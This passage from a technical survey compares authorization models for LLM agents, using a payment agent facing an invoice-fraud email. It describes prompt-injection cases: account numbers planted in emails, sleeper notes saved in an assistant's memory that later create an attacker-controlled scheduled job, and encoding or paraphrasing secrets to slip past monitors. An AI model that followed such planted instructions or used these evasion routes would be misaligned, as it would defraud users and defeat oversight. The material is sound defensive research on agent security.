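Datalog over an agent's history can express all seven rules for the payment agent, as long as the recorded facts are accurate. This is a good reason to use it if the company wants corroboration or rules about time. For the March invoice, however, ABAC with reliable labels is enough. Authorization logics are most useful for delegation, though they differ from Datalog partly in notation, since SecPAL's policies translate into Datalog with constraints.

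In the table, "if supplied" means that the language can test a condition once other software has worked out the answer.

| Rule | RBAC | ABAC | Trust labels | Datalog over the history | Authorization logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the amount | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No payment after an outside email | No | If supplied | Yes | Yes | If supplied |
| Account number from an approved source | No | If supplied | Yes, with a label per argument | Yes | Checks who vouches for the number, not where the agent got it |
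| Dependence through any number of steps | No | If supplied | Yes | Yes | Yes for delegation; data flow if supplied |
| Agreement of independent sources | No | If supplied | Only through endorsement | Yes, given facts about independence | Some can count sources; independence if supplied |
| Trust on one subject | No | Fixed list, if sources are supplied | Only with separate labels for each subject | Yes | Yes, including delegation |
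| Order, expiry and withdrawal | No | Expiry; the rest if supplied | No | Yes | Expiry in some; withdrawal by deleting the statement |

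## Whether the sources behind an action can be identified

In that comparison, ABAC can enforce most of the company's rules only if other software supplies the sources. This software runs outside the model, so it can record the model's context and output, but not which words in the context produced the account number. The agent could write its own justification, but it may leave out the source that mattered.

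There are two things to find out: what led the agent to choose the action, and where the value of each argument came from. The answers can differ:

| Case | What led to the payment | Source of the account number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest invoice | User's request | Supplier register |
| Changed bank details | User's request | Outside email |
| Email demanding early payment to Acme | Outside email | Supplier register |

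A check on the account number would allow the early payment even though an outsider prompted it. In the GitHub attack, a stranger's issue likewise led the agent to publish the user's own data.

Even perfect identification of the sources behind an action wouldn't settle whether to allow it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. To do this, the agent needs the file identifier in the search results. If the same results also contain an instruction to send a copy to an attacker, both the identifier and the instruction may influence what the agent does next, but only the identifier serves the user's request.

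### Counting everything the agent has read

The most cautious method, like the low-watermark rule, treats everything in the model's context as a cause of the agent's next action. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) specify a strict version in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*. The software keeps a running list of every item that has appeared in the context, including earlier tool results and the agent's own messages. A summary inherits the sources of whatever it summarizes. If the software can't complete the list, it refuses the action.

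This method misses very few sources, because the model can't remove a source by rewording what it read. But the method can't distinguish between the two March payments, because it counts the outside email as a cause of both.

In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the owner can release a blocked action by approving it. The software computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the action's type, causes, arguments and target, and the approval applies only to that digest. An approval to pay account 4417 therefore can't release a payment to 9082, and the agent can't use it twice. The owner still has to check the account number in the request.

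Most tasks would need such approvals. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) expect that a monitor using this method would have to hold back nearly every external effect once the agent had read anything untrusted.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measured the cost of a related approach. One part of their system, PACE, draws a graph of the recorded paths by which untrusted data could have reached a risky call. It deliberately overestimates how far an attacker's influence may have spread, and usually has to block the call if it finds a path. Another part checks what the call would do against permissions derived from the user's request. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on a selection of AgentDojo cases, with Qwen-3.8-27B running the agent:

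| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Influence paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permissions only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |

Tracing influence stopped the attacks but also kept the agent from completing most of its tasks. Checking permissions stopped as many attacks and let the agent complete far more tasks. The combination did well because the permission check could restore calls that the path check had blocked. A restored call may lose the formal guarantee that the path check provides, so PACE's strongest theorem doesn't generally cover the version that Li and colleagues tested.

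### Matching arguments to sources

A narrower method ignores what led the agent to pay and looks only at the values in the call. AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, lets the policy's author list the arguments that need a trusted source. The author also labels the tools and output fields that count as trusted or untrusted. A rule for the company might be:

```
grant pay {
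    action: write
    resource: "bank_account/transfers"
    intent: [pay_bill]
    budget: 1
    bound_params: [account]
}
```

AgentCap refuses the call if it finds the account number only in untrusted material. The legitimate payment passes because 4417 is in the register, and the fraudulent one fails because 9082 appears only in the email. The amount can come from the email because the rule doesn't list it. If the rule listed `recipient` instead of `account`, the fraudulent payment would also pass, since the recipient is Acme in both cases.

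Like FORGE's argument rules, this check doesn't show whether the agent got the value from the trusted source. That is usually harmless for an account number, but a short or common value, such as a quantity of 12, could match an unrelated number in a trusted document.

The opposite error is to miss a real match. Kairos, the system by Hempel and colleagues, accepts a value x if it equals some value t from the trusted set T after a small clean-up:

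```
x is trusted   if   norm(x) = norm(t) for some t in T
```

The function `norm` changes capitals to lower case and removes spaces, so an account number written with spaces would match the same number without them, but not a version with hyphens. It also can't match a correctly calculated total to the amounts it came from. If the agent paid two invoices of 4,200 and 1,300 euros together, the total of 5,500 might not appear in any source.

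If the Kairos monitor fails to match an account number to its trusted source, it holds back a legitimate payment, but if it misses secret data in an outgoing message, the secret gets out. Matching is therefore much safer for approving account numbers than for detecting leaks.

### Taking a source away

Another method tests influence directly by removing a source and running the model again. If the output stays the same, the source apparently didn't influence it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2024) proposed an early version for language models, in which the output keeps only the labels of the inputs that influenced it.

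The second run supplies the comparison that a monitor of a single run lacks. For the March invoice, the second run could keep the fraudster's email but replace its account number with an invented one ending in 1111. An agent that uses the register would still pay 4417, while an agent that uses the email would switch from 9082 to 1111. Removing the whole email would work less well, because neither agent would have the amount to pay and there might be no second payment to compare.

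The test can miss an influence when two sources agree. If the fraudster sends two emails that both name account 9082, removing either one leaves the other, so each looks irrelevant. The company would have to remove both emails together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of sources. The test can also find an influence that isn't there, because a model may answer differently when it runs twice on the same input.

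Existing agent defences, including MELON's masked re-run, use variations of this test. According to Hempel and colleagues, AttriGuard has a model rewrite commands in untrusted text as third-person reports, then replays the agent's decision. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard blocks it.

Rewriting instructions as reports should work well against "Send the money to account 9082." But the fraudster can instead state that Acme's account has changed, which is already a report. The rewritten email would still contain the false number, and the agent would probably propose the same payment.

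### Asking a second model

A second model can use context that a matching rule ignores, for example to match a hyphenated account number to the one in the register. It can also make errors that are hard to predict, and if it reads the attacker's text, the attacker can try to manipulate its output.

Kairos uses a second model only for actions that its fixed policy can't approve. If the account number matches the register and the other checks pass, the policy releases the payment without using the second model. If the number is 9082, Kairos holds the payment and gives the second model the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and the origin of each value. Hempel and colleagues describe the origin in plain words, such as "supplied by" a particular file, because models tend to treat the label "untrusted" as a verdict.

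When Kairos refused every action its policy couldn't approve, agents running on GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of AgentDojo tasks. When a second model decided those cases instead, they completed 85.1%, with about the same attack success rate. In tests with an attacker who kept rewriting the planted text, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. These attacks exploited tasks that told the agent to follow a document, because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. A task such as "Pay the invoice as instructed" could cause the same mistake.

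ToolFence also limits the second model's role (Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*; a different Li from PACE's). Before the agent starts, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes the permissions for the task. For the March invoice, it might write:

```
pay:   recipient   from the user's request
       account     from get_supplier, field "account"
       amount      from search_mailbox, field "body"
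       uses        1
```

An ordinary program then matches every call against these permissions. If the agent needs a permission that the first model didn't foresee, a separate model reviews the request. The legitimate payment passes without review. In the attack, 9082 doesn't match the account number returned by the register, so the program rejects the payment. As with Sapien, the protection depends on the first model choosing the register as the source of the account number.

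ToolFence's own tests suggest that matching values is worth the trouble. The table shows results on ASB with Llama 3.3-70B running the agent:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Second model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| ToolFence without checks on argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| ToolFence without review of new permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% |
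| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |

The checks on argument values provided most of the security, while the reviews mainly helped the agent finish its work. Still, the model that judged every call did nearly as well as the full system, so a second model is a reasonable choice when nobody has time to write a detailed policy.

### Results on the same set of tasks

All of these systems have results on AgentDojo. In the table, each cell gives the figure without the protection, then with it.

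| System and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| Kairos, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| MELON, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.9% | 72.5% → 63.8% |
| AttriGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.5% | 72.5% → 59.1% |
| SARA, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 66.7% |

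Only the last three rows come from the same test, which SARA's developers ran. SARA combines a record of what prompted an action with checks on the action's arguments. The other rows use different models and different selections of attacks. AgentCap and Kairos were run only once per setting, so small differences, such as Kairos's apparent gain in completed tasks, may be due to chance.

An attack's success rate can depend more on the test conditions than on the system being tested. In SARA's test, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. PACE reports results for the most successful type of attack on each model, and with gpt-5.6-luna, 36.1% of those attacks succeeded against CaMeL. A low success rate in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist attacks under other conditions.

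PACE reduced the success rate of the worst type of attack on AgentDojo from 48.0% to zero with Qwen, and from 100% to 8.1% with gpt-5.6-luna. Its effect on task completion is harder to judge. On the full sets of tasks, the completion rate was at most three percentage points lower with PACE than without protection. But on the smaller selection of tasks used to test PACE's parts, the completion rate on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

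With GPT-4o, some of the attacks that succeeded against AgentCap only changed what the agent told the user, which a monitor of tool calls can't stop. Others succeeded because the policy's author hadn't listed the argument that the attacker changed, or hadn't labelled the field that carried the attacker's value. With GPT-5.4, a third of attacks succeeded without AgentCap and none succeeded with it. The developers wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the user tasks, which is easier than writing a policy for whatever a company's staff might ask an agent to do.

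Attacks that unfold over many steps are harder to stop. On AgentLAB, which spreads an attacker's text across several records, ToolFence reduced attack success with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues explain that the scattered text can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission.

### How a source gets lost

#### Rewritten values

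An attacker can tell the agent to translate a secret, encode it or send it in pieces. PACE looks for a fixed list of encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and fragments. Hempel and colleagues assume that a misled agent may do everything the attacker asks except deliberately disguise where a value came from. If the agent does disguise a value's source, Kairos can still make every effect pass through the monitor, but the monitor may approve effects it should reject.

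This is a big assumption for protecting secrets, since the attacker can choose the wording of the instructions. It matters less for the account number, because 9082 won't match 4417 no matter how the fraudster writes it.

#### Outsiders' text from a trusted tool

A reliable tool can still return something a stranger wrote. Suppose the supplier register has a remarks field that suppliers can fill in themselves. A fraudster with a supplier's login writes, "New account: …9082." If the policy trusts everything the register returns, 9082 becomes a trusted value and the policy allows the payment.

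Labelling each field separately would prevent this, and AgentCap supports such labels. But someone has to know who can write to every field and keep the labels up to date when the software changes. AgentCap's failures with unlabelled fields stem from this requirement.

#### Notes that the agent saves

The record of where planted text came from can also be lost when the text is saved in a note, like the earlier one about Acme's new account. Maloyan and Namiot call such attacks sleeper channels because the text does nothing until a later, apparently harmless request.

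They worked through an example in the source code of OpenClaw, the personal assistant mentioned earlier. An attacker emails a tip about a daily "health check" that includes a web address. The assistant summarizes the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from the email. The assistant finds the note and creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's web address every day. Because the owner made the request, OpenClaw treats the job as the owner's. The owner may see that the assistant is creating a scheduled job, but not that the address came from a stranger.

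OpenClaw puts markers around outside text, such as an email, when it shows the text to the model. However, Maloyan and Namiot found no later check that uses these markers to decide whether an action may run.

They propose attaching to each note, saved skill and scheduled job a record of its sources, and checking those sources before any action with lasting or outside effects. They prove that the check is sound under seven assumptions about the installation. The guarantee requires the software to record every relevant read and write at ten points, of which their published code covers five. They haven't yet measured how often the attacks succeed or how much ordinary work the check would block.

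Kairos has a simpler rule for files it monitors. Anything the agent writes gets the combined label of everything it has read so far. A note about Acme's account would then be labeled untrusted, but so would every other file the agent wrote after opening the email. AgentCap leaves long-term memory to future work.

#### Repetition

A value can also gain trust when a tool repeats it. Suppose the agent reads 9082 in the fraudster's email and passes it to a tool that checks whether account numbers have a valid format. The tool returns "9082: valid." A monitor that accepts values from successful tool calls would then treat the tool as a second source for the number, although the tool got the number from the agent.

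SARA has a rule against this. A separate model reads each tool result on its own, without the user's task, and looks for text that would prompt a particular action. If it finds any, SARA records the tool, the argument and the value:

```
tool: pay      argument: account      value: …9082
```

If the agent later proposes that value for that argument, SARA doesn't count its reappearance in the history as support. SARA can approve the value only on the basis of the user's request or the permissions it derived from that request. Without this rule, the attack success rate rose from 0.06% to 0.65% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 0.75% on AgentDyn. These rates are small, but the rule didn't consistently change how many tasks the agent completed.

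The rule could be too strict when Acme really changes banks. Suppose Acme writes, "Please pay into our new account, …5520", and staff confirm the change by phone and update the register. The register is now good evidence for the new number. But SARA has already recorded 5520 as a value that an email proposed, and the register lookup is just another entry in the history. As *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes the rule, SARA would refuse the payment unless the user supplied the number.

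SARA could also miss the fraud. It begins its full review only after the separate model finds text that prompts an action. An invoice that just lists 9082 under "Bank details" might look like ordinary information, in which case the review would never start and the payment would go through. SARA's developers exclude attacks that work only through false data, so their good results are weak evidence of how it would handle this case.

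#### Handover between agents

Suppose one agent reads the mail and another makes payments. After reading a fraudster's email, the first sends the second the message "Pay Acme 4,200 euros, account …9082." If the second agent's monitor treats this message as the task, it will treat the fraudster's account number as part of a trusted request.

AgentCap has careful rules for passing on permission. The first agent can give the second a signed token, and the new token must satisfy:

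```
action′ = action       resource′ = resource
budget′ ≤ budget       expiry′ ≤ expiry       depth′ < depth
```

Here `depth` is the number of times agents may pass the permission on again. The second agent can therefore never do more than the first, and an agent outside the chain can't use the token. In small controlled tests, AgentCap stopped all nine attempts to expand such permissions or use them in unrelated sessions.

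The chain records who passed on the permission to pay, not where the account number came from. A first agent with permission to pay Acme could pass on both the permission and the false number, and every signature would still be valid. The message therefore also needs to carry the number's source. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking between contexts to future work. FORGE's shared graph can keep the number connected to its source, provided all messages between the agents go through the graph.

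### True and false claims from the same source

Even a complete record of a claim's sources can't show whether the claim is true. In a test of ToolFence on 285 unauthorized proposals, many of them constructed by its developers, the full set of checks wrongly accepted five. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. The account number did come from the user, so checking its source couldn't help.

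A paired-worlds test, the design of *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), isolates this problem by keeping a claim fixed and changing whether it is true. The company could build such a test from an email sent from Acme's usual address, which gives a new account ending in 5520:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Text and sender of the email | Identical | Identical |
| What happened | Acme changed banks | A fraudster took over Acme's mailbox |
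| Recorded source of 5520 | Acme's usual address | Acme's usual address |
| Right decision | Pay 5520 | Refuse |

Without other evidence, every method in this section would give the same answer in both worlds. An agent told to trust Acme's address would pay the fraudster in World B, and an agent told to distrust it would refuse the correct account in World A. To tell the worlds apart, the company needs evidence that depends on what happened. For example, if an employee calls the phone number in the register, Acme can confirm the change in World A and deny it in World B.

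## What source-based rules cost compared with roles and attributes

Someone can phone Acme to check whether its account has changed, but doing this for every invoice would take too much time. One drawback of any rule is therefore how often it requires a person to check a payment. A rule can also stop the agent from finishing its task, slow down each tool call, take a lot of work to write and maintain, or not mean what its author intended.

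### Approvals and unfinished tasks

Many published completion rates make labels look worse than they are. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed approval, then compared the result with an unprotected agent that could act without any approval. A company worried about planted text would instead have a person approve every payment, much as GitHub Copilot Chat asks before any tool call that does more than read.

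They propose two measures that take approvals into account. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that break the policy, so that a person has to approve them:

```
HITL load = sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks
TCR@k     = share of all tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k
```

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes alone. The load leaves out failed tasks because Kolluri and colleagues expect a person to notice and stop an agent that keeps retrying a blocked action. An agent that fails most of the hard tasks can therefore have a low load, so the load means little without the completion rate.

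The paper compares four agents on AgentDojo. The first needs approval for every consequential call, which is how a cautious company might apply a role rule. The second labels its whole context and needs approval only when a call breaks the label rules. The third is FIDES, and the fourth is Prudentia, the paper's own extension of FIDES. The table gives averages over five rounds.

| Model and agent | Approvals | Finished alone | Finished with approvals |
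|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, approve every consequential call | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole-context label | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5, approve every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5, whole-context label | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

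Even the crude whole-context label cut approvals by between a fifth and a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed. But with GPT-4o, it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and finished fewer tasks on its own, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the model plans.

Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by telling the planner about the rules. Tool descriptions state which calls are consequential, and the planner can see its context's label. Before opening a hidden variable, it is supposed to write down why it needs the text and which calls it will make afterwards. In one run, the user asked for the day's appointments and a password reset link. The planner noted that neither task needed a consequential call, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without asking for an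 endorsement, even though this made its context untrusted. For the March invoice, the same reasoning would favour getting the amount from the reading model and leaving the email closed.

All of this happens in the planner's instructions. FIDES still checks every call, so a bad plan can waste a person's time but can't bypass the check.

On WASP, a set of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the agent that needed approval for every consequential action averaged 1.0 to 3.7 per task. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither required reading untrusted text.

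Labels also replace only the approvals that guard against attacks. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can't detect when a model misunderstands the request or makes something up. If a company's auditors want a signature on every payment, labels don't reduce the number of signatures it needs.

### Continuing after a refusal

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of agents abandoning tasks after a refusal. Its monitor, also called APPA, returns each refusal with a list of permitted ways to continue. The paper proves that an agent can never satisfy a failed trust requirement by reading more, because reading can only lower a label. The agent needs either a ruling that permits one exact call or a registered program that cleans or relabels the data. If an earlier step is missing, the agent can complete it first.

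An agent can also avoid the problem by reading untrusted text in a branch, a temporary copy of itself. The branch starts with the parent agent's label and returns only values whose form the parent fixed in advance, such as a yes or no, a number within limits or an item from a closed list. It could return the amount of the March invoice, for example. If the company's policy treats such values as trusted, the parent's label doesn't fall. But a field for an account number would accept either 9082 or 4417, because both have the right form. Kravchenko and colleagues state that checking a value's form doesn't make it true.

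They measured what recovery adds on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that they designed, with GPT-5.6 Luna running the agent:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 0% |
| Without branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without the list of ways to continue | 35.0% | 0% |

Most of the completed tasks therefore depended on recovery. The benchmark favours APPA, since its scenarios exercise exactly these mechanisms. On AgentThreatBench, which other developers wrote, APPA completed 64% to 76% of tasks under ordinary prompts, while unprotected agents completed 83% to 92%. (Some of APPA's misses were correct answers that lacked an exact phrase the scoring required.)

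A ruling can come from a fixed rule, a person or a second model. Kravchenko and colleagues don't report how many rulings the agents needed, so some tasks that would otherwise have gone unfinished may have required extra approvals instead.

### Approvals for 1,000 payments

In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 payments, 600 of which involve an outside email. Fifty of the 1,000 payments go to account numbers that aren't in the supplier register. Forty of these numbers come from outside emails, and five of those 40 payments are fraudulent. Users type the other 10 numbers into requests that involve no outside email.

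| Rule | Approvals | What goes through without one |
|---|---|---|
| The role may pay | 0 | Everything, including the five frauds |
| The role may pay, with approval each time | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Whole-context label | 600 | The 10 typed numbers, even if a fraudster dictated one by phone |
| The account must come from the register | 50 | Wrong amounts, and false entries in the register |

The last rule also makes fraud easier to notice, because one in 10 approval requests is fraudulent, compared with one in 120 under the whole-context label and one in 200 if a person approves every payment. Someone who has approved 119 honest invoices in a row is unlikely to look hard at the next one. Each of the 50 approvals under the last rule may take longer, though, because a new account number requires a phone call, while a familiar invoice needs only a glance.

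A plain attribute rule that compares the account with the register would require approval for the same 50 payments without tracking sources. Source tracking reduces the number of approvals here only if the company also trusts account numbers that users type, which cuts the total to 40 but allows the phone fraud. The per-argument source rule therefore has little advantage over ordinary ABAC for this payment. It is more useful for arguments that the company can't look up, such as the delivery address for a one-off order.

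### Delay

Checking a fixed rule takes almost no time (under a millisecond per step in Sapien), and comparing labels should be similarly quick. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does to keep its labels high. With o4-mini on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kolluri and colleagues counted an average of 2.6 turns for the agent with a whole-context label, 3.4 for FIDES and 7.9 for Prudentia. With GPT-4o, the average cost per task ranged across the four sets of tasks from 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the whole-context label and from 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. They hadn't yet tried to reduce these figures, and they didn't record times in seconds.

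Six cents is trivial for a 4,200-euro payment, but perhaps not for an agent that sorts thousands of emails a day. Waiting for a person to approve a call probably takes far longer than the extra turns, so a design that adds five turns and removes one approval may well finish sooner.

### Writing the policy

Language models can already write policies for roles and attributes, but they make many mistakes. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026; a different Zhou from ELBA's) gives the example of a company where finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. The obvious policy puts the network exception in a separate rule, which is valid Cedar but also lets managers on the network pay outside business hours.

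Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements of this kind, with one attempt each. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar 98% of the time but met every check in only 34% of cases. Claude Opus 5 produced valid Cedar 100% of the time and met every check in 31% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, met every check in 47% of cases after training on verified examples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one pipeline generated the checks for both training and testing, so the small model may partly have learned how that pipeline resolves ambiguous requirements.

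Before the last stage of its training, the small model got 43% right. Its score rose to 64% when the researchers showed it which checks it had failed, with examples of wrongly decided requests, and let it try again. Telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points.

AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, builds this feedback into the writing process. A reviewer, who can be a person or a model, first approves small statements that each cover one requirement. AutoCedar uses them to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler finds any request for which the policy violates these limits. On 200 requirements with known correct policies, AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

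On CedarBench, a separate set of 221 tasks, AutoCedar took an average of 9 to 25 seconds and 2 to 4 cents per task, depending on the model. The tasks came with the vocabulary and limits already defined, so these figures exclude the reviewer's work, which is likely to be the largest cost.

Neither paper lists a rule about where an agent got an argument. Their tasks cover conditions such as roles, time windows, spending thresholds and revoked permissions. Mondl and colleagues' *Autoformalization* paper comes closer, because its schema has a place for taints, but the rules it describes don't use them. So there is no good evidence on how well models write source rules. Writing the Cedar policy shouldn't be harder, since a source is one more attribute. The written requirement is more likely to be the problem. For example, "Pay approved suppliers up to 10,000 euros" doesn't specify which source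 to believe about an account number, so a model would have to guess or ask.

### Maintaining the labels

Source rules also need labels for tools and fields, and maintaining these labels is work that roles don't require. APPA lets a company add them gradually. Data from an unlabeled tool counts as "unknown", which matters only when a sensitive call depends on it. APPA then uses a registered program to determine the label, and blocks the call if no such program exists. The company could label its mailbox and supplier register first and its calendar later.

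Labels can become wrong even when the policy hasn't changed. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They suggest writing a description of each tool's effects and checking it against the tool's behaviour after every update. This would also help attribute rules, but a label system depends on such descriptions for every tool that handles the data.

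### Checking what the policy means

Cedar's proofs take the attributes in a request as given. If the agent itself fills in the list of sources, the proofs cover only the sources it reports, which may differ from the ones it used.

The vocabulary can also be wrong. In an example by Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an album with her band. If the schema records the role "band member" but not which band, members of every other band can download the album too, and no later check will catch the mistake. FORGE's rule that accepted any known destination had a similar gap.

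Zhou and Zhang add that a correct policy's restrictions can be lost before a request reaches the tool. Suppose the policy permits sending one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail to anyone. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver to Bob as well. This problem affects source rules more than roles, because the payment service may have no field for the source of an account number.

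Like AIRGuard, Surapani and colleagues separate evidence from authority in their survey of 89 sources. They use one graph to record who passed authority to whom and another to record where information came from, and they argue that the decision about a tool call needs both. For the March invoice, roles and attributes can cover the first graph (whether this agent may pay Acme, and how much), and a source rule can cover the second (whether the account number came from somewhere the company trusts). This is a good argument for combining the models, since a source rule alone would let any agent with a well-sourced account number make payments.

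Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent authorization. The main unresolved gaps they identify are enforcement while the agent runs and limits on aggregation, meaning what an agent can put together from separately permitted pieces. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem with spending. If a user permits one purchase and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each may buy one item without breaking its own limit. Preventing this takes a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it, which neither a role nor a trust label provides.

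### Which results are comparable

The four agents in Kolluri and colleagues' table had the same tasks, models and label policies, so their approvals and completion rates are directly comparable. AutoCedar and direct generation are also directly comparable. The three versions of APPA are roughly comparable, although the full version ran earlier than the other two.

APPA's 88% and Prudentia's 73% don't show that APPA is better, because the tasks and models were different. Prudentia's figure also excludes every task that needed an approval, while APPA's may include tasks that needed a ruling. APPA's tests also included two versions of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues note that the policies they wrote for FIDES didn't express several of the benchmark's rules, such as sending something exactly once. The FIDES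 results therefore reflect those policies more than FIDES itself.

AutoCedar's 89% and GPT-6 Astra's 34% aren't comparable either, because AutoCedar could revise its policy after each failed check, while Astra had one attempt and was tested on different requirements.

Attack results from different generations of models shouldn't be ranked together. Kravchenko and colleagues tried AgentDojo's attacks on an unprotected GPT-5.6 Luna in 160 office runs, and none worked, so a score of zero with a defence in place would be little evidence that the defence works. They also found that AgentDojo tasks tend to end once the agent has acted, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent could have carried on working.

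None of these studies ran roles, attributes, labels and history rules on the same tasks while counting all five costs. Zhou and Zhang outline a benchmark that could. Each task would state what the user has authorized without prescribing how to do it, and the test would change permissions or interrupt services partway through. It would record interruptions, delay and tokens, along with any permissions the agent held but never used. Until someone builds it, a comparison across all the designs has to rest partly on judgement:

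| Design | Tasks left undone | Approvals | Delay | Writing and upkeep | Checking the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Few, if the role is broad | None or all | Negligible | Low | Easy |
| Attributes | Few, if the records are current | Exceptions only | Negligible | Moderate, more for each argument | Provable in Cedar, if the attributes are true |
| Whole-context label | Many, if nobody can approve | Many | Negligible | Low, but needs labels on sources | Easy |
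| Labels per argument, with hidden text | Fewer, with a capable model | Few, with a capable model | Extra model turns | High | Harder, because it depends on every tool's labels |
| Rules over the history | Depends on the exceptions someone writes | Depends on the same exceptions | Waits for a complete record | High | Harder, especially with recursion |

### Choosing a design

Roles are enough when the agent doesn't need to take the dangerous action, or when a person will approve it every time anyway. A company that pays ten invoices a month should probably give its agent permission to prepare payments and let an employee send them.

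If the company has a reliable record of the right answer, attributes are the better choice. For the March invoice, the company would compare the account with the supplier register and accept a delay when a supplier changes banks.

A whole-context label suits agents that seldom read outside text before they act. For example, an agent that restarts internal servers when staff ask would need approval only on the rare occasions when it had also opened a web page. The label is a poor choice for an agent that pays invoices, because more than half the payments might start with an outside email and so need approval.

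Labels on individual arguments are worth using when an agent often has to act on outside material and the company has nothing to compare it with. The planning model also needs to be good enough to work with text it can't see, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests.

Rules over the history make sense when the decision depends on several agents, the order of events, or an approval that someone may withdraw. If the company only wants to know whether a manager has approved this payment, it can keep a record of approvals and check it with an ordinary attribute.
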